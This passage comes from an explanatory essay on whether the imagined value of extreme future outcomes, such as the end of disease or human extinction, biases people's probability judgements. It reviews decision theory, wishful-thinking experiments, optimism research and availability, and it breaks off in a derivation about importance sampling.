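# Does imagined value distort probability judgements about extreme future outcomes?

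## What would it mean for imagined value to distort a probability?

People who think about the long-term future have to judge the probability of outcomes they imagine as extremely good or bad, such as a world without disease or the extinction of humankind. Psychologists have studied since the 1930s whether judgements of value and probability interfere with each other, and especially whether people expect what they hope for. The question also matters to decision theory, because decision theorists usually compare risky options by multiplying probabilities by values, assuming that the two were judged separately.

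Suppose Ruth, who has no special influence over world affairs, wonders whether disease and poverty will have ended by 2150. She judges how good such a world would be by thinking about the suffering it would spare and the lives people could lead. To judge how likely it is, she needs trends in child mortality, the record of economic growth, and the history of medicine and war. She then reflects that far fewer parents would lose a child in that world, and it now seems better to her. She has learned nothing about whether it will happen, so if her probability still rises or falls, the value she imagines has distorted it.

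### Why decision theory keeps the two apart

Ruth's answer about likelihood is a subjective probability, a number from 0 to 1 for how confident she is that the outcome will come about. Value is how good or bad the outcome would be, apart from how likely it is. It has two aspects: valence, which is just whether the outcome is good or bad, and extremity, which is how far it lies from the ordinary in either direction. The end of disease and the end of humankind have opposite valence, and both are extreme. To get an expected value, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products:

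EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Under the orthodox theory of rational choice, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), an agent should prefer the option with the highest expected value. The units of value come from choices between gambles, an idea that Frank Ramsey introduced and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern later developed. On a scale where the present state of the world has a value of 0 and Ruth's healthy, prosperous world has a value of 1,000, a modest improvement is worth 10 if she is indifferent between getting it for certain and having a 1% chance of that world. Measuring value this way already relies on people treating a 1% chance as a 1% chance.

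In the best-known version of the theory, by Leonard Savage (1954), beliefs and desires are about different things. An agent has beliefs about states of the world, the features she is unsure about and cannot control, and desires about outcomes, the good or bad things that follow. One of Savage's axioms, P4, requires that the prize not affect which event she judges more likely. If Ruth would rather win £10 if it rains tomorrow than if a coin lands heads, she must think rain more likely than heads, and she should still choose rain when the prize is £10,000.

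Savage needed this axiom because he wanted to infer a person's beliefs from her choices, which works only if the prizes don't affect her beliefs. That doesn't mean real people satisfy it. Yet until the 1980s, theorists usually built the same separation into their models of actual behaviour. Weber (1994) recalls in *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights* that they did so partly because any dependence between evaluations of probability and value looked "a priori irrational".

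### Four rival hypotheses

The most familiar suspicion is that people judge an outcome more probable because they want it, or less probable because they dread it. Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, call this causal effect the desirability bias. Its everyday name is wishful thinking.

Another possibility is that people overestimate the probability of both paradise and catastrophe because both are so extreme. Weber describes one way this could happen. When people are unsure of a probability, they may lean towards the error that would do them less harm. If a doctor tells a patient she has a "slight chance" of skin cancer, underestimating that chance could kill her, while overestimating it would only lead to some needless check-ups, so she settles on a higher number. With a very good outcome, too low an estimate can also be the worse mistake,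 since people may not make the effort that would have brought it about.

Great value might also lower the probability a person assigns to an outcome. *Wishful Thinking about the Future* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2009) notes that hope can make people more cautious because they brace themselves against disappointment or feel that a confident forecast would tempt fate. People may also distrust any claim about stakes that large, whether the predicted outcome is good or bad.

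Under the last hypothesis, imagined value doesn't change what people believe. They may state a higher probability to encourage others, or act as if the probability were higher, while their actual confidence is still based on the evidence.

| Hypothesis | Belief about a very good outcome | Belief about a very bad outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wanting raises probability | too high | too low |
| Extremity raises probability | too high | too high |
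| Great value lowers probability | too low | too low if from distrust of large claims, too high if from bracing for the worst |
| Value affects only words or actions | unchanged | unchanged |

Desire and extremity predict the same effect for good outcomes, so an experiment that used only good outcomes could not tell them apart. The hypotheses can also be true at the same time. If hope adds five percentage points to Ruth's estimate and the fear of disappointment subtracts five, her estimate will look unbiased. Opposing effects can also cancel out in an average over many people.

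### What can pass for a desirability bias

Suppose Ruth gives a good outcome a 40% probability when the facts warrant only 10%. She is overoptimistic, whatever the cause of her error. Her hopes may have caused it, but she may also have read an outdated report, or she may tend to give too high a percentage for any event, welcome or unwelcome. Krizan and Windschitl give the example of people who underestimate their risk of a disease because nobody has properly told them what makes a person vulnerable to it. These people are overoptimistic, but wishing need not have contributed to their error.

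A correlation between hopes and expectations is also weaker evidence of distortion than it looks. Before the American presidential election of 1932, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters expected Roosevelt to win and 73% of Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. Preference may have shaped expectation, which would be wishful thinking. Expectation may instead have shaped preference, as when voters drift towards the likely winner. Or a third factor may have shaped both. For example, a voter who had heard that a candidate was thoughtful had a reason to like him and a reason to expect that others would. Krizan and Windschitl point out that this last possibility is very hard to rule out, because a researcher must control for what each person has learned as well as how much.

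Similarly, in Ruth's subject, if a medical researcher both hopes for and expects the end of disease, her hope may have made it seem more likely to her. She may instead have come to care about the prospect because she thought it achievable, or her work may have shown her both how much suffering there is and how fast treatments improve.

Sometimes, moreover, desire raises a probability quite properly. A runner who badly wants to win will train harder, and so her chances really are better for her wanting it. Savage's separation does not fit her case, because whether she wins is not a state of the world beyond her control. Richard Jeffrey's theory (1965) has room for it. He gave the desirability of an act A as

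Des(A) = Σ Des(Aᵢ) · P(Aᵢ | A)

where the Aᵢ are the different ways in which the act might turn out. Each probability is conditional on the act itself, so a smoker may assign a long life one probability if she quits and another if she does not. What she wants affects what she does, and what she does affects her prospects.

Ruth has no such influence over the outcome. She may still reason that millions of people want disease to end and that many of them are working on it. This is evidence, but it would be equally good evidence for someone who did not care, so her own wish adds nothing to it. Justified confidence is harder to separate from wishful thinking in a health minister or the head of a research laboratory, who may have some of both.

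### Predictions, likelihood judgements and bets

Researchers measure people's expectations in three ways. They may ask for an outcome prediction, in which people say which outcome will happen without giving a probability ("Will Team A or Team B win?"). They may ask for a likelihood judgement, in which people say how probable an outcome is, usually as a number. Or they may offer people bets and infer their expectations from the ones they accept.

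People's predictions don't always match their own probability judgements. Someone who thinks Team A has a 60% chance of winning would be expected to predict a win for Team A. But Park, Windschitl and colleagues (2023), in *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, cite work on petroleum exploration in which many experts predicted that a well would succeed even though they had put its chance of success below 30%. Park and colleagues think that people treat a request for a prediction as permission to voice a hunch. They asked 101 people to imagine a co-worker asking about a close football match. The co-worker asked for a prediction in one version and a likelihood judgement in another, with two possible answers each time. Participants saw the prediction question as more of an invitation to go by a hunch.

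This matters for extreme futures because the clearest experimental support for a desirability bias, according to the meta-analysis in Krizan and Windschitl's 2007 review, comes from predictions about games of chance. If people are asked to predict whether disease and poverty will have ended by 2150, someone who thinks the chance is 1% will answer no, and so will someone who thinks it is 3% or 40%. Such predictions can't reveal a distortion among small probabilities, which are often the ones in dispute.

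An advantage of bets is that people lose money when they are wrong, but bets are still hard to interpret. In some card experiments, the participant already stands to win money if a marked card comes up. If she also bets on that card, she wins both the prize and the bet or loses both, whereas a bet against it would reduce her winnings if the card came up. Krizan and Windschitl suggest that people may dislike betting against themselves, though they knew of no research that had tested this. Such a dislike would look exactly like wishful thinking even if people's beliefs were sound. The chapter *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* notes more generally that the probabilities elicited from an expert can reflect "other stakes the expert may have in the events of interest".

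With an extreme outcome those other stakes become very large. Suppose Ruth thinks the end of poverty exactly as likely as not. An extra £100 would be worth 10 units to her in a world like the present one, and only 2 units in a world where everybody already has plenty. She will then want much better odds before she bets on abundance. If *p* is the probability that an observer infers from the odds at which she is indifferent, then

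p / (1 − p) = (0.5 × 2) / (0.5 × 10) = 1/5

so the observer puts her belief at one in six, when it is one in two. Bets on human extinction fail more simply, since no winner could collect.

### When belief is sound and behaviour is not

Suppose an outcome worth 1,000 units has a 1% chance of happening, so its expected value is 10 units. Ivo believes the chance is 3%. Nadia correctly believes it is 1% but acts as if it were 3%. Both will give up as much as 30 units for this prospect, three times its expected value. Only Ivo has a distorted belief, but someone who saw only their choices could not tell him from Nadia, or either of them from a person who believed the chance was 1% and valued the outcome at 3,000 units.

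Nadia's pattern is called probability weighting, which means acting as if a probability were larger or smaller than the one she states or has been told. Kahneman and Tversky (1979) made it central to their account of choice in *Prospect Theory*. They replaced probabilities with decision weights, which are generally lower than the probabilities but higher when the probability is small. They suggested that the extra weight on small chances helps explain why people buy both insurance and lottery tickets.

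A pair of choices that Maurice Allais devised shows how behaviour can part from expected value when nobody is mistaken about the odds. There are a hundred tickets. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a lottery in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Now take away the $2,400 from those same 66 tickets in both options. What remains is a choice between 34 tickets that pay $2,400 and 33 that pay $2,500, and many of the same people switch to the $2,500. No assignment of values to the prizes fits both choices if people weigh each prize by its probability. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) count the example against the principle that the worth of a gamble is linear in its probabilities. (Others say that ending up with nothing is worse when one has turned down a sure thing, in which case the values have changed and the weights have not.)

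One could tell Ivo and Nadia apart by convincing both of them that the chance is 1%. Ivo should then offer at most 10 units, while Nadia, who already knew the chance was 1%, will still offer 30.

Ivo may have made his error for a reason unrelated to value, such as misreading a table. If he gave a lower probability to an outcome worth only 10 units on the same evidence, that would show that value had influenced him. The same test applies to Nadia. Kahneman and Tversky's weights depend on how small the probability is, so if she treats every 1% chance as 3%, whether the prize is trivial or enormous, the size of the prize has not distorted the probability.

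### Forecasts that nobody can score for decades

A weather forecaster who says "30%" on many days can check that figure by counting how often it rained on those days. Ruth makes one forecast about one world, and she will not be alive in 2150 to see the result. Even the result might be only weak evidence about whose forecast was better. If Ivo had said 3%, Nadia had said 1%, and the outcome did not occur, then Nadia had given 99% to what happened and Ivo 97%. That favours her figure by a ratio of only 1.02 to 1. A hundred comparable and independent forecasts, with the outcome failing to occur every time, would favour her by about eight to one.

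The delay may also affect the bias. Krizan and Windschitl argue that people restrain their wishes when they expect the truth to come out, which they call a verifiability constraint. Almost all the experiments use small stakes and outcomes that participants learn soon afterwards, so this restraint is strongest there. Ruth will never have to face the result of her forecast, so perhaps her hopes influence it more. That is a conjecture, and a bias found with playing cards could equally be absent when people think about something as serious as poverty.

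A desirability bias has to be inferred indirectly, but detecting it doesn't require a standard for what the facts warrant, as showing that Ruth is overoptimistic would. An experimenter can give two randomly chosen groups the same evidence, make one group want the outcome more, and compare their average probabilities. This works whatever the true chance is. In a card-draw experiment, a prize of a few coins is enough to make one group want a particular card. An experimenter can also make a description of a distant future more or less attractive, but cannot randomly assign people to a lifetime of caring about the end of disease, or to their hopes and fears about advanced AI. Most of the evidence on the convictions people actually hold about such futures is therefore correlational and doesn't rule out any of the three causal routes.

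## Does wanting an outcome make people judge it more likely?

Much of the experimental evidence on this question comes from card draws, because psychologists can control which card people hope for. Krizan and Windschitl trace the method to Marks (1951), who used it with children. She set out five pairs of packs. Both packs in a pair contained the same share of picture cards, from 10% in one pair to 90% in another, but drawing a picture card from the "winning" pack earned the child a point, and drawing one from the "losing" pack lost the child a point. Marks told the children these shares and asked them before each draw whether they expected a picture card, meaning "what you really believe will happen". When only 10% of the cards were picture cards, almost half of the children expected to draw one if it would win them a point, but none did if it would lose them a point.

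Irwin (1953) gave the same task to undergraduates. Over all the packs, 61% expected a marked card when it would win them points and 48% when it would lose them points. Hopes affected the adults' predictions, though much less than the children's. The adults can't have had better evidence for the cards they wanted, because they knew the chances were the same in both packs.

Neither Marks nor Irwin gave people a reason to be accurate. Rotter objected in 1954 that participants may report a wish simply because they have no need to separate it from what they really expect. Crandall and colleagues (1955) therefore stressed accuracy in their instructions, and desire then affected predictions only when exactly half the cards were marked. Budescu and Bruderman (1995) offered small payments for correct predictions and still found a smaller effect at other proportions. They also wondered whether people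 felt they could influence the draw, which would have partly justified their optimism. In two of three experiments, it made no difference whether the participant or the experimenter picked the card.

### The pooled results

Krizan and Windschitl combined experiments of this kind in a meta-analysis and analysed outcome predictions separately from likelihood judgements. They measured the effect of desire on predictions as an odds ratio, where 1 means no effect. In Irwin's experiment, 61 people in 100 expected the marked card when it would win points, which gives odds of 61 to 39, or about 1.56. When it would lose points, the odds were 48 to 52, or 0.92. Dividing 1.56 by 0.92 gives an odds ratio of 1.7.

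For likelihood judgements, they used a standardised difference, *g*. This is the gap between the average answers in two conditions, divided by the standard deviation (how widely individual answers spread around their average). If the standard deviation is 20 percentage points, a *g* of 0.20 is a gap of four points.

| What people forecast | Kind of answer | Samples | People | Effect of desire | 95% confidence interval |
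| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Games of chance | Outcome prediction | 12 | 841 | odds ratio 2.26 | 1.89 to 2.71 |
| Games of chance | Likelihood judgement | 9 | 286 | *g* = 0.01 | −0.10 to 0.12 |
| Contests and other naturalistic events | Likelihood judgement | 5 | 409 | *g* = 0.20 | 0.08 to 0.31 |

An odds ratio of 2.26 is roughly what would result if 60% of people predicted a card when they wanted it and 40% predicted it when they did not. This figure excludes the children in Marks's study, whom Krizan and Windschitl left out because their odds ratio, 15.9, was so far from the others. The effect tended to be largest when half the cards were marked, but the differences between proportions of marked cards were not statistically significant.

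On average, wanting an outcome did not change the probability people gave it in games of chance. But the nine samples included only 286 people, about 32 each, and their results varied more than chance would explain. About half pointed towards less optimism about the desired outcome. Biner and colleagues (1998) found a clear effect in a card draw for a hamburger, where hungry participants were more confident of picking the winning card than participants who had eaten. The narrow confidence interval around zero is also based on the assumption that all the studies estimate a single true effect, but opposite effects may have cancelled out.

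Paying or urging people to be accurate made little difference to the pooled results. The odds ratio for predictions was 2.09 in studies with such incentives and 2.31 in studies without them, and the corresponding values of *g* for likelihood judgements were −0.05 and 0.04. Krizan and Windschitl warn against concluding that incentives don't matter, since each comparison rested on a handful of samples. (The participant numbers they give for these subgroups also don't add up to their overall totals.)

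Outside games of chance, the average effect was small but positive, and the experiments again disagreed. Price (2000) divided people arbitrarily into two darts teams, and each team rated its own players' chances 3 to 10 percentage points higher than the other team did. Klein (1999) promised people $15 if a particular one of two contestants won a dot-estimation game. The promise affected their probability judgements only when they had first seen a contestant win a round, perhaps because desire affects judgement only when people have some evidence to interpret.

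Krizan and Windschitl's experiment suggests how wanting an outcome could make people either more optimistic or more pessimistic about it. They paid participants more if a teammate beat an opponent at trivia. Participants were too optimistic about the teammate in easy categories, such as fast-food chains, and too pessimistic in hard ones, such as baroque music. Wanting the teammate to win seems to have made people think more about what the teammate knew and less about what the opponent knew. Similarly, someone with a million dollars riding on a Honduran figure skater winning an Olympic medal might dwell on Honduras's warm climate and become more pessimistic.

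If caring about the end of disease makes Ruth think harder about that one outcome, she may overestimate its probability when the evidence she finds is mostly encouraging and underestimate it when the evidence is mostly discouraging.

### Why predictions and probabilities part company

People who are told that four cards in ten are marked can answer a question about probability by repeating that figure. Predicting whether the next card will be marked leaves them more room for choice, because a marked card will come up 40% of the time. In *The desirability bias in predictions*, Windschitl, Smith and colleagues (2010) considered four reasons why desire might affect that prediction. First, the experimenter, who knew which card would pay in the older studies, might have asked the question in a leading tone. Second, desire might make a 40% chance seem higher. Third, people might need less confidence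 to predict something good, so they would predict a card they want at 40% but not one they don't want. Fourth, they might treat the prediction as partly a guess and guess the outcome they want.

Windschitl and colleagues had a computer tell participants which cards would pay and record their predictions. The experimenter knew neither, and so could not lead participants by tone of voice. Fifteen students each made predictions about 30 packs of ten cards. Some cards would win them a dollar, some would lose them a dollar and others were worth nothing, and each correct prediction earned 25 cents. Their predictions still favoured the cards they wanted. The group was small, though each student made many predictions.

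The remaining explanations have different implications. If wanting an outcome made a "four in ten" chance seem larger, people should also state higher probabilities for it. If people only needed less confidence to predict an outcome they wanted, their predictions should be biased even when the choice doesn't feel arbitrary. Windschitl and colleagues conclude from their five experiments that people are often realistic about probabilities, and that hope influences their predictions when they have to guess.

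Park and colleagues then tested events without stated odds. They assigned each of 269 students a college basketball team by coin toss and promised them a candy bar if that team won. The students watched about six minutes of the game, and the video stopped with ten seconds left, when the white team was a point behind but had the ball. Of the students asked to predict the winner, 75% named their own team, compared with 49% of those asked which team was more likely to win. Both questions offered the same two answers, so the difference can't have come from the response scale. It fits the researchers' view that asking for a prediction encourages people to go on a hunch.

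In a similar study of 314 people, which used an obstacle race, only those given the runner in second place answered differently when asked to predict the winner than when asked who was more likely to win. Of these, 82% predicted that he would win, but only 44% called him the more likely winner. People given the leading runner answered both questions in much the same way, because the runner they wanted to win was also the one the evidence favoured.

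The race results also suggest that desire can affect likelihood judgements. Across both runners, 68% of people who had to choose the more likely winner chose their own runner, as did 65% of those who answered on a six-point scale. The percentages participants gave afterwards also favoured the preferred runner, unlike the equivalent ratings in the basketball study. Some people may have chosen percentages to match the forecast they had just made, but the result is still evidence against a simple rule that desire distorts predictions and leaves probability judgements unchanged.

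People often make predictions when they talk publicly about the long-term future. Someone who says that disease will have ended by 2150 may be expressing a hope, and may make a weaker claim if asked for a probability.

### Is it the reward or the attention?

Maya Bar-Hillel and David Budescu tested several times whether wanting an outcome changes how likely people judge it to be. In 1995 they asked people how likely a particular colour was to come up in a random draw from a visual display or a jar of beads, and promised some of them money if it did. Krizan and Windschitl's review reports no significant effect in two of these experiments and, in the other two, a weak tendency for people to judge the colour less likely when they stood to win money.

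They next used invented contests, such as two firms competing for a contract. Asking people to imagine that they held shares in one of the firms made no difference. Promising a ticket for a $75 lottery if a given outcome occurred raised its judged probability slightly (*g* = 0.15). The effect disappeared when the same kind of ticket depended on whether the Dow Jones index would move by 20 points or more in a week. They had also offered $20 to the most accurate participant, and some participants' comments suggested that this had limited wishful thinking.

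Football fans are notorious for expecting their own side to win, so the World Cup seemed a better place to look for desirability bias. In *Predicting World Cup results* (Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Amar, 2008), people who were promised money if a randomly chosen team won its next game gave that team a higher probability of winning than did people who would be paid if its opponent won. In most experiments, this difference would have counted as desirability bias. In a follow-up, however, people also judged a team more likely to win when the researchers drew their attention to it without promising any money.

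Bar-Hillel and colleagues prefer the explanation that the reward worked by making the team stand out. They prefer it because it is simpler, so their result leaves open whether wanting a team to win adds to the effect of noticing it. Testing this would require comparing a team that pays with an equally conspicuous team that doesn't. The finding matters for imagined futures because people tend to think a lot about outcomes they care about. Someone who spends years thinking about a world without poverty might overestimate its probability because it stands out to her from the alternatives, even if her wish had no further effect.

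### Desire and the handling of evidence

Unlike someone judging a draw from a pack of cards with a known proportion of good outcomes, Ruth must look for relevant facts, decide which to trust and combine them into a number. Her hopes could influence each step. Krizan and Windschitl cite Gilovich (1991), who wrote that people ask whether they *can* believe a welcome claim but whether they *must* believe an unwelcome one.

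Ditto and Lopez (1992) gave people a bogus test for an enzyme deficiency. Participants who thought the deficiency was bad for them took longer to accept that the test had finished, repeated it more often and judged it less accurate than participants who thought the deficiency was harmless. Kunda (1987) told people that half of marriages in the United States end in divorce and described a person to them. Some read that this person was independent, for example, and others that the person was not. Whichever version they read, participants thought the traits they shared with the person would protect a marriage, and on average they put their own risk of divorce at 20%.

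To separate hope from prior expectation, Tappin, van der Leer and McKay (2017), in *The Heart Trumps the Head*, recruited 900 Americans before the 2016 presidential election. Many wanted Donald Trump to win but expected Hillary Clinton to, so a poll that put Clinton ahead would confirm their expectation but disappoint them. Participants rated their confidence about who would win on a slider with Clinton at one end and Trump at the other. They then read a short report of national polls, randomly chosen to favour one candidate or the other, and used the slider again.

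Among the 811 people in the final analysis, those who got welcome news shifted their beliefs further towards it than those who got unwelcome news. Desire accounted for about 4% of the variation in updating that the other factors left unexplained. People also updated more when the news contradicted their expectations than when it confirmed them, partly because many had started so close to the end of the slider that they had no room to become more confident. Among the 370 people who had started out less sure, the median shift was about 3 points out of 100 after welcome news and under 1 point after unwelcome news.

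This is closer to Ruth's situation than the card tasks are, because people had to interpret evidence to judge how likely a consequential event was. But Tappin and colleagues could randomly assign only the polls, not people's hopes. A Trump supporter who sincerely thought that pollsters undercounted Trump voters had a good reason to learn more from a poll with Trump ahead than from one with Clinton ahead. Some of the asymmetry could therefore reflect what each candidate's supporters believed about polls rather than what they hoped would happen.

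Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot (2019), in *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation*, gave people an outcome to hope for. In their game, 84 people watched telephones and televisions pass on a conveyor belt, for as long as they liked, and then judged whether the factory made mostly telephones or mostly televisions. Each player had an "investment" in one type of factory. Players gained points if they were in that type and lost points if they were in the other, whatever they answered. They also received a reward for a correct answer and a penalty for a wrong one, so they did best by judging honestly.

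Players nevertheless decided too often that they were in the factory they had invested in. They mistook 31% of the undesirable factories for desirable ones and only 25% of the desirable factories for undesirable ones. They also stopped watching sooner when they reached the conclusion they wanted, and needed a smaller share of the items to support it. A second study with 92 people showed the same pattern.

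Gesiarz and colleagues analysed the decisions with a drift-diffusion model. In this model a person's leaning is a point between two boundaries, one for each answer. Evidence pushes the point about, with some random noise, and the person answers when it reaches a boundary. The average speed of its movement, the drift rate *v*, was

v = β₀ + β₁ · evidence + β₂ · desirability

Wanting an outcome can bias a judgement by starting it closer to the desired conclusion or by changing how fast it moves as evidence comes in (the drift). The best-fitting model included both effects. The starting point was only slightly off centre, at 0.512 on a scale where 0.5 is neutral, but 87% of players had a faster drift in the desirable factory than in the undesirable one. A head start should matter less as evidence accumulates, but a biased drift can keep adding to the error, so if Ruth has a hopeful bias, more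 reading would not necessarily correct it.

The experiment shows that desire can affect a judgement even when people can gather evidence freely and are paid to be right. It can't show how far a stated probability about the future would have moved, because the players were judging a present fact and had to choose one of two answers. The quality of the evidence probably matters too, since Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2022), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, found more wishful thinking when the visual evidence was more ambiguous.

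### Could wishful thinking be rational?

Bayes' theorem describes how a rational person revises a probability. She multiplies her prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Melnikoff and Strohminger (2024) argue that wishful thinking is compatible with this formula, even though nothing in it refers to what she wants. Borghi and Shankar (2025) explain in *A Comment on "Bayesianism and Wishful Thinking are Compatible"* that Melnikoff and Strohminger attribute wishful thinking to affective prediction errors, which are differences between how people feel and how they expected to feel. On their account, people who adopt a goal start to have feelings about the evidence that others don't share, and they treat these feelings as further information. Two people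 with the same prior beliefs can therefore look at the same public evidence, reach opposite conclusions and both calculate correctly, because each also uses their own feelings as private evidence. Melnikoff and Strohminger tested the idea in five experiments.

Suppose Ruth starts at even odds that disease will end and reads a report that favours neither side. If she feels better than she expected to, and treats that feeling as 1.5 times as probable in a world where disease will end, she will arrive at odds of 1.5 to 1, or 60%. Her arithmetic is correct, but her mood while reading is very weak evidence about medicine in 2150, and if its true likelihood ratio is 1, she should have stayed at 50%. The account may explain how wishful thinking arises in people who reason well, but it doesn't imply that their probabilities are accurate.

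### Optimism about one's own life

One large body of research does concern outcomes years ahead. Since Weinstein's work, psychologists have asked people to compare their own chance of an event such as heart disease with that of an average person of their age and sex, usually on a scale from −3 (much less likely) to +3 (much more likely). The average answer for bad events is typically below zero. Many researchers have taken this as proof of unrealistic optimism, because a group can't be safer than its own average.

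Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, argue that the scale can produce this result without any optimism. They imagine people who know their own future perfectly. About 6% of people in Britain get lung cancer, so 6% of these people correctly circle +3. The other 94% know they are safe, and suppose they circle a modest −1. The average is

0.06 × 3 + 0.94 × (−1) = −0.76

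which a researcher would report as optimism, although nobody has made a mistake. For the answers to balance, the unlucky few would have to circle a number nearly 16 times as far from zero as everyone else's, and the scale stops at 3. Small samples make matters worse, since they are more likely to include too few of the unlucky people than too many. With 5 in a hundred where there should be 6, the average falls to −0.80.

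A further artefact comes from honest errors about how common an event is. People tend to overestimate rare risks, because a guess about a small number has more room to be too high than too low. Suppose people believe that 12% of them get a disease when the true figure is 6%, and each has had a test that is right 80% of the time. By Bayes' theorem, someone who tests positive should put her own risk at about 35%, and someone who tests negative at about 3%. Because the disease is rarer than they think, fewer of them test positive than they would expect, and their average estimate of their own risk is just under 11%. That is too pessimistic, but because it is below the 12% risk they assign to the average person, they seem to think themselves safer than average.

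These artefacts should make people look pessimistic about rare *good* events, since most people will not experience those either, whereas genuine optimists would overestimate their chances of experiencing them. Harris and colleagues point out that earlier studies mostly compared rare misfortunes with fairly common good events, such as owning a home, for which the artefacts and real optimism would produce the same answers. In five studies that controlled for the artefacts, they found no remaining optimism.

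Other researchers have used a different method to argue that unrealistic optimism is real. In *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk*, Garrett and Sharot (2014) asked 32 people to estimate the chance that each of 80 misfortunes, such as a burglary, would happen to them and to an average person. The participants then saw the actual frequency of each misfortune and estimated again. They changed their estimates of their own risk more when the actual frequency was good news than when it was bad. The paper came out after Harris and Hahn's original criticism of 2011 but before the five studies of 2017, so it doesn't address the later studies.

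If a woman behind a locked gate puts her own risk of burglary at 20% and the average at 30%, then hearing that the average is 30% gives her no reason to change her estimate of her own risk, even though the figure is higher. Garrett and Sharot therefore repeated the analysis with good and bad news defined by people's estimates of the *average* risk. The asymmetry remained in how people revised estimates of their own risk. With the same definition, revisions to estimates of the average risk showed no reliable asymmetry after Garrett and Sharot adjusted for other differences, chiefly that people had overestimated the average more often than they had underestimated it.

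Ruth's question is about humankind's future rather than her own, so it is more like the question about the average person. The experiment's strongest evidence for optimistic updating therefore does not apply to her, unless the future of the world matters to her in something like the way her own health does.

### Bracing for disappointment

People also brace themselves against disappointment, according to studies that Krizan and Windschitl describe. Shepperd and colleagues (2000) found that students who were short of money rated their chance of receiving an extra bill from their university higher than better-off students did. Taylor and Shepperd (1998) found that students were more pessimistic about testing positive for an invented enzyme deficiency if they had heard it was severe than if they had heard it was benign. In both studies, the people with more to lose gave the bad outcome a higher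 probability, which is the reverse of wishful thinking.

People seem to brace for bad news mainly when it would affect them personally, and they do it more as the news gets closer. Similarly, Gilovich and colleagues (1993) found that people's confidence in their own performance on a task was highest well in advance and fell as the task drew near, when they also thought more about what might go wrong. People had some control over their performance, so this doesn't isolate the effect of desire, but it does suggest that optimism is easier when an event is further away.

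### When no result is due

Ruth is judging an outcome a century away, so she won't be embarrassed by the result or have to brace for its announcement. Her evidence is also far more open to interpretation than a conveyor belt of telephones. Armor and Taylor (1998), whom Krizan and Windschitl cite, argued that unrealistic optimism is most common when an outcome is distant, ambiguous and controllable. Ruth's outcome is distant and ambiguous, but she can't control it.

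Desire does not necessarily have a larger effect on judgements about the far future. Rewards for accuracy did not clearly reduce the bias in card games, so removing the prospect of being proved wrong might not clearly increase it. Wishes about 2150 may also be weaker than they sound, since people can sincerely say that the end of disease would be wonderful and still feel less strongly about it than a hungry student feels about a meal. The studies that did ask about events years ahead concerned people's own health and fortunes, and their interpretation is the most disputed.

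Even if the effect of desire stayed the same size, its importance for extreme outcomes would depend on how it acts on small probabilities. Suppose that wanting an outcome raises a judgement of 50% to 54%, which corresponds to a *g* of 0.20 when the standard deviation is 20 points. If desire adds four points to any probability, 1% becomes 5%, and the expected value of an outcome worth 1,000 units rises from 10 to 50. If desire instead multiplies the odds by a constant, the factor that raises 50% to 54% raises 1% to less than 1.2%, and the expected value rises only to about 12. We can't tell from the card experiments which of these is right, because even the rarest cards made up a tenth of the pack.

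## Do extreme outcomes seem more likely whether they are good or bad?

Many of the card experiments compared a card that would win people something with one that would lose them something. If both cards seem more likely than a card worth nothing, and by the same amount, this comparison will show no difference. Krizan and Windschitl found an average effect of zero for likelihood judgements in games of chance, but that therefore doesn't settle whether extreme outcomes seem more likely. To find out, researchers have to compare very good and very bad outcomes with ordinary ones.

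### Judging frequency by what comes to mind

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. Tversky and Kahneman described this shortcut in 1973 and called it availability. It usually works, since common things are easier to remember, but it fails when something other than frequency makes examples memorable. For example, a driver remembers her one serious crash but has forgotten almost all of her thousands of uneventful trips.

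*Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu, 2018) reviews the evidence that extreme events come to mind more easily. In 1978 Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people how often various causes of death occur. People's estimates were strongly correlated with how many instances they could recall, and they overestimated a cause more if it killed many people at once, was usually fatal or attracted a lot of media coverage. Strong emotion, whether pleasant or unpleasant, also makes a memory last longer, so a gambler might recall a jackpot as easily as a driver recalls a crash.

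Lieder and colleagues argue that availability bias may be a side effect of making good decisions quickly, although psychologists usually treat it as a plain mistake.

### Why a mind with little time should favour extremes

To evaluate an action, a person needs its expected utility (the expected value defined earlier). Real actions have countless possible outcomes, and she has time to imagine only a few. The obvious method is to imagine each outcome as often as it would really occur and average the utilities. This gives the right answer on average, but it works badly with so few imagined outcomes.

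Lieder and colleagues illustrate the problem with Russian roulette. The player has a five-in-six chance of a thrill worth 1 unit and a one-in-six chance of dying, which counts as a loss of a billion units. Someone who simulated rounds at their true frequencies would need 51 of them to be at least 99.99% sure of declining the game. A motorcyclist without a helmet who has a one-in-a-million chance of disaster would need to simulate almost 700,000 rides to have an even chance of imagining the disaster at least once.

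Statisticians solve such problems with importance sampling. They draw outcomes from a different distribution, *q*, which favours the important ones, and then weight each draw to undo the favouritism:

w(o) = p(o) / q(o)

estimate = Σ w(oⱼ) · u(oⱼ) / Σ w(oⱼ)

Here p(o) is the outcome's true probability, u(o) is its utility, and the sums run over the outcomes drawn. If an outcome is drawn ten times as often as its true probability implies, each draw counts for a tenth as much.

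Some choices of *q* give better estimates than others. The expected squared error of an estimate is its squared bias (how far off it is on average) plus its variance (how much it scatters from one attempt to the next). As the number of samples *s* grows, the squared bias shrinks in proportion to 1/s² and the variance only in proportion to 1/s. Lieder and colleagues therefore look for the *q* with the smallest variance, which is approximately

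variance ≈ (1/s) · Σ p(o)² · (u(o) − E)² / q(o)

where E is the action's expected utility. The values of *q* must add up to 1, so a larger share for one outcome means a smaller share for another. The best division is the one where a little more *q* would reduce the variance equally whichever outcome received it. The reduction at each outcome is proportional to p(o)² · (u(o) − E)² / q(o)², so this quantity has to be the same for all of them, and therefore

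q(o) ∝ p(o) · |u(o) − E|

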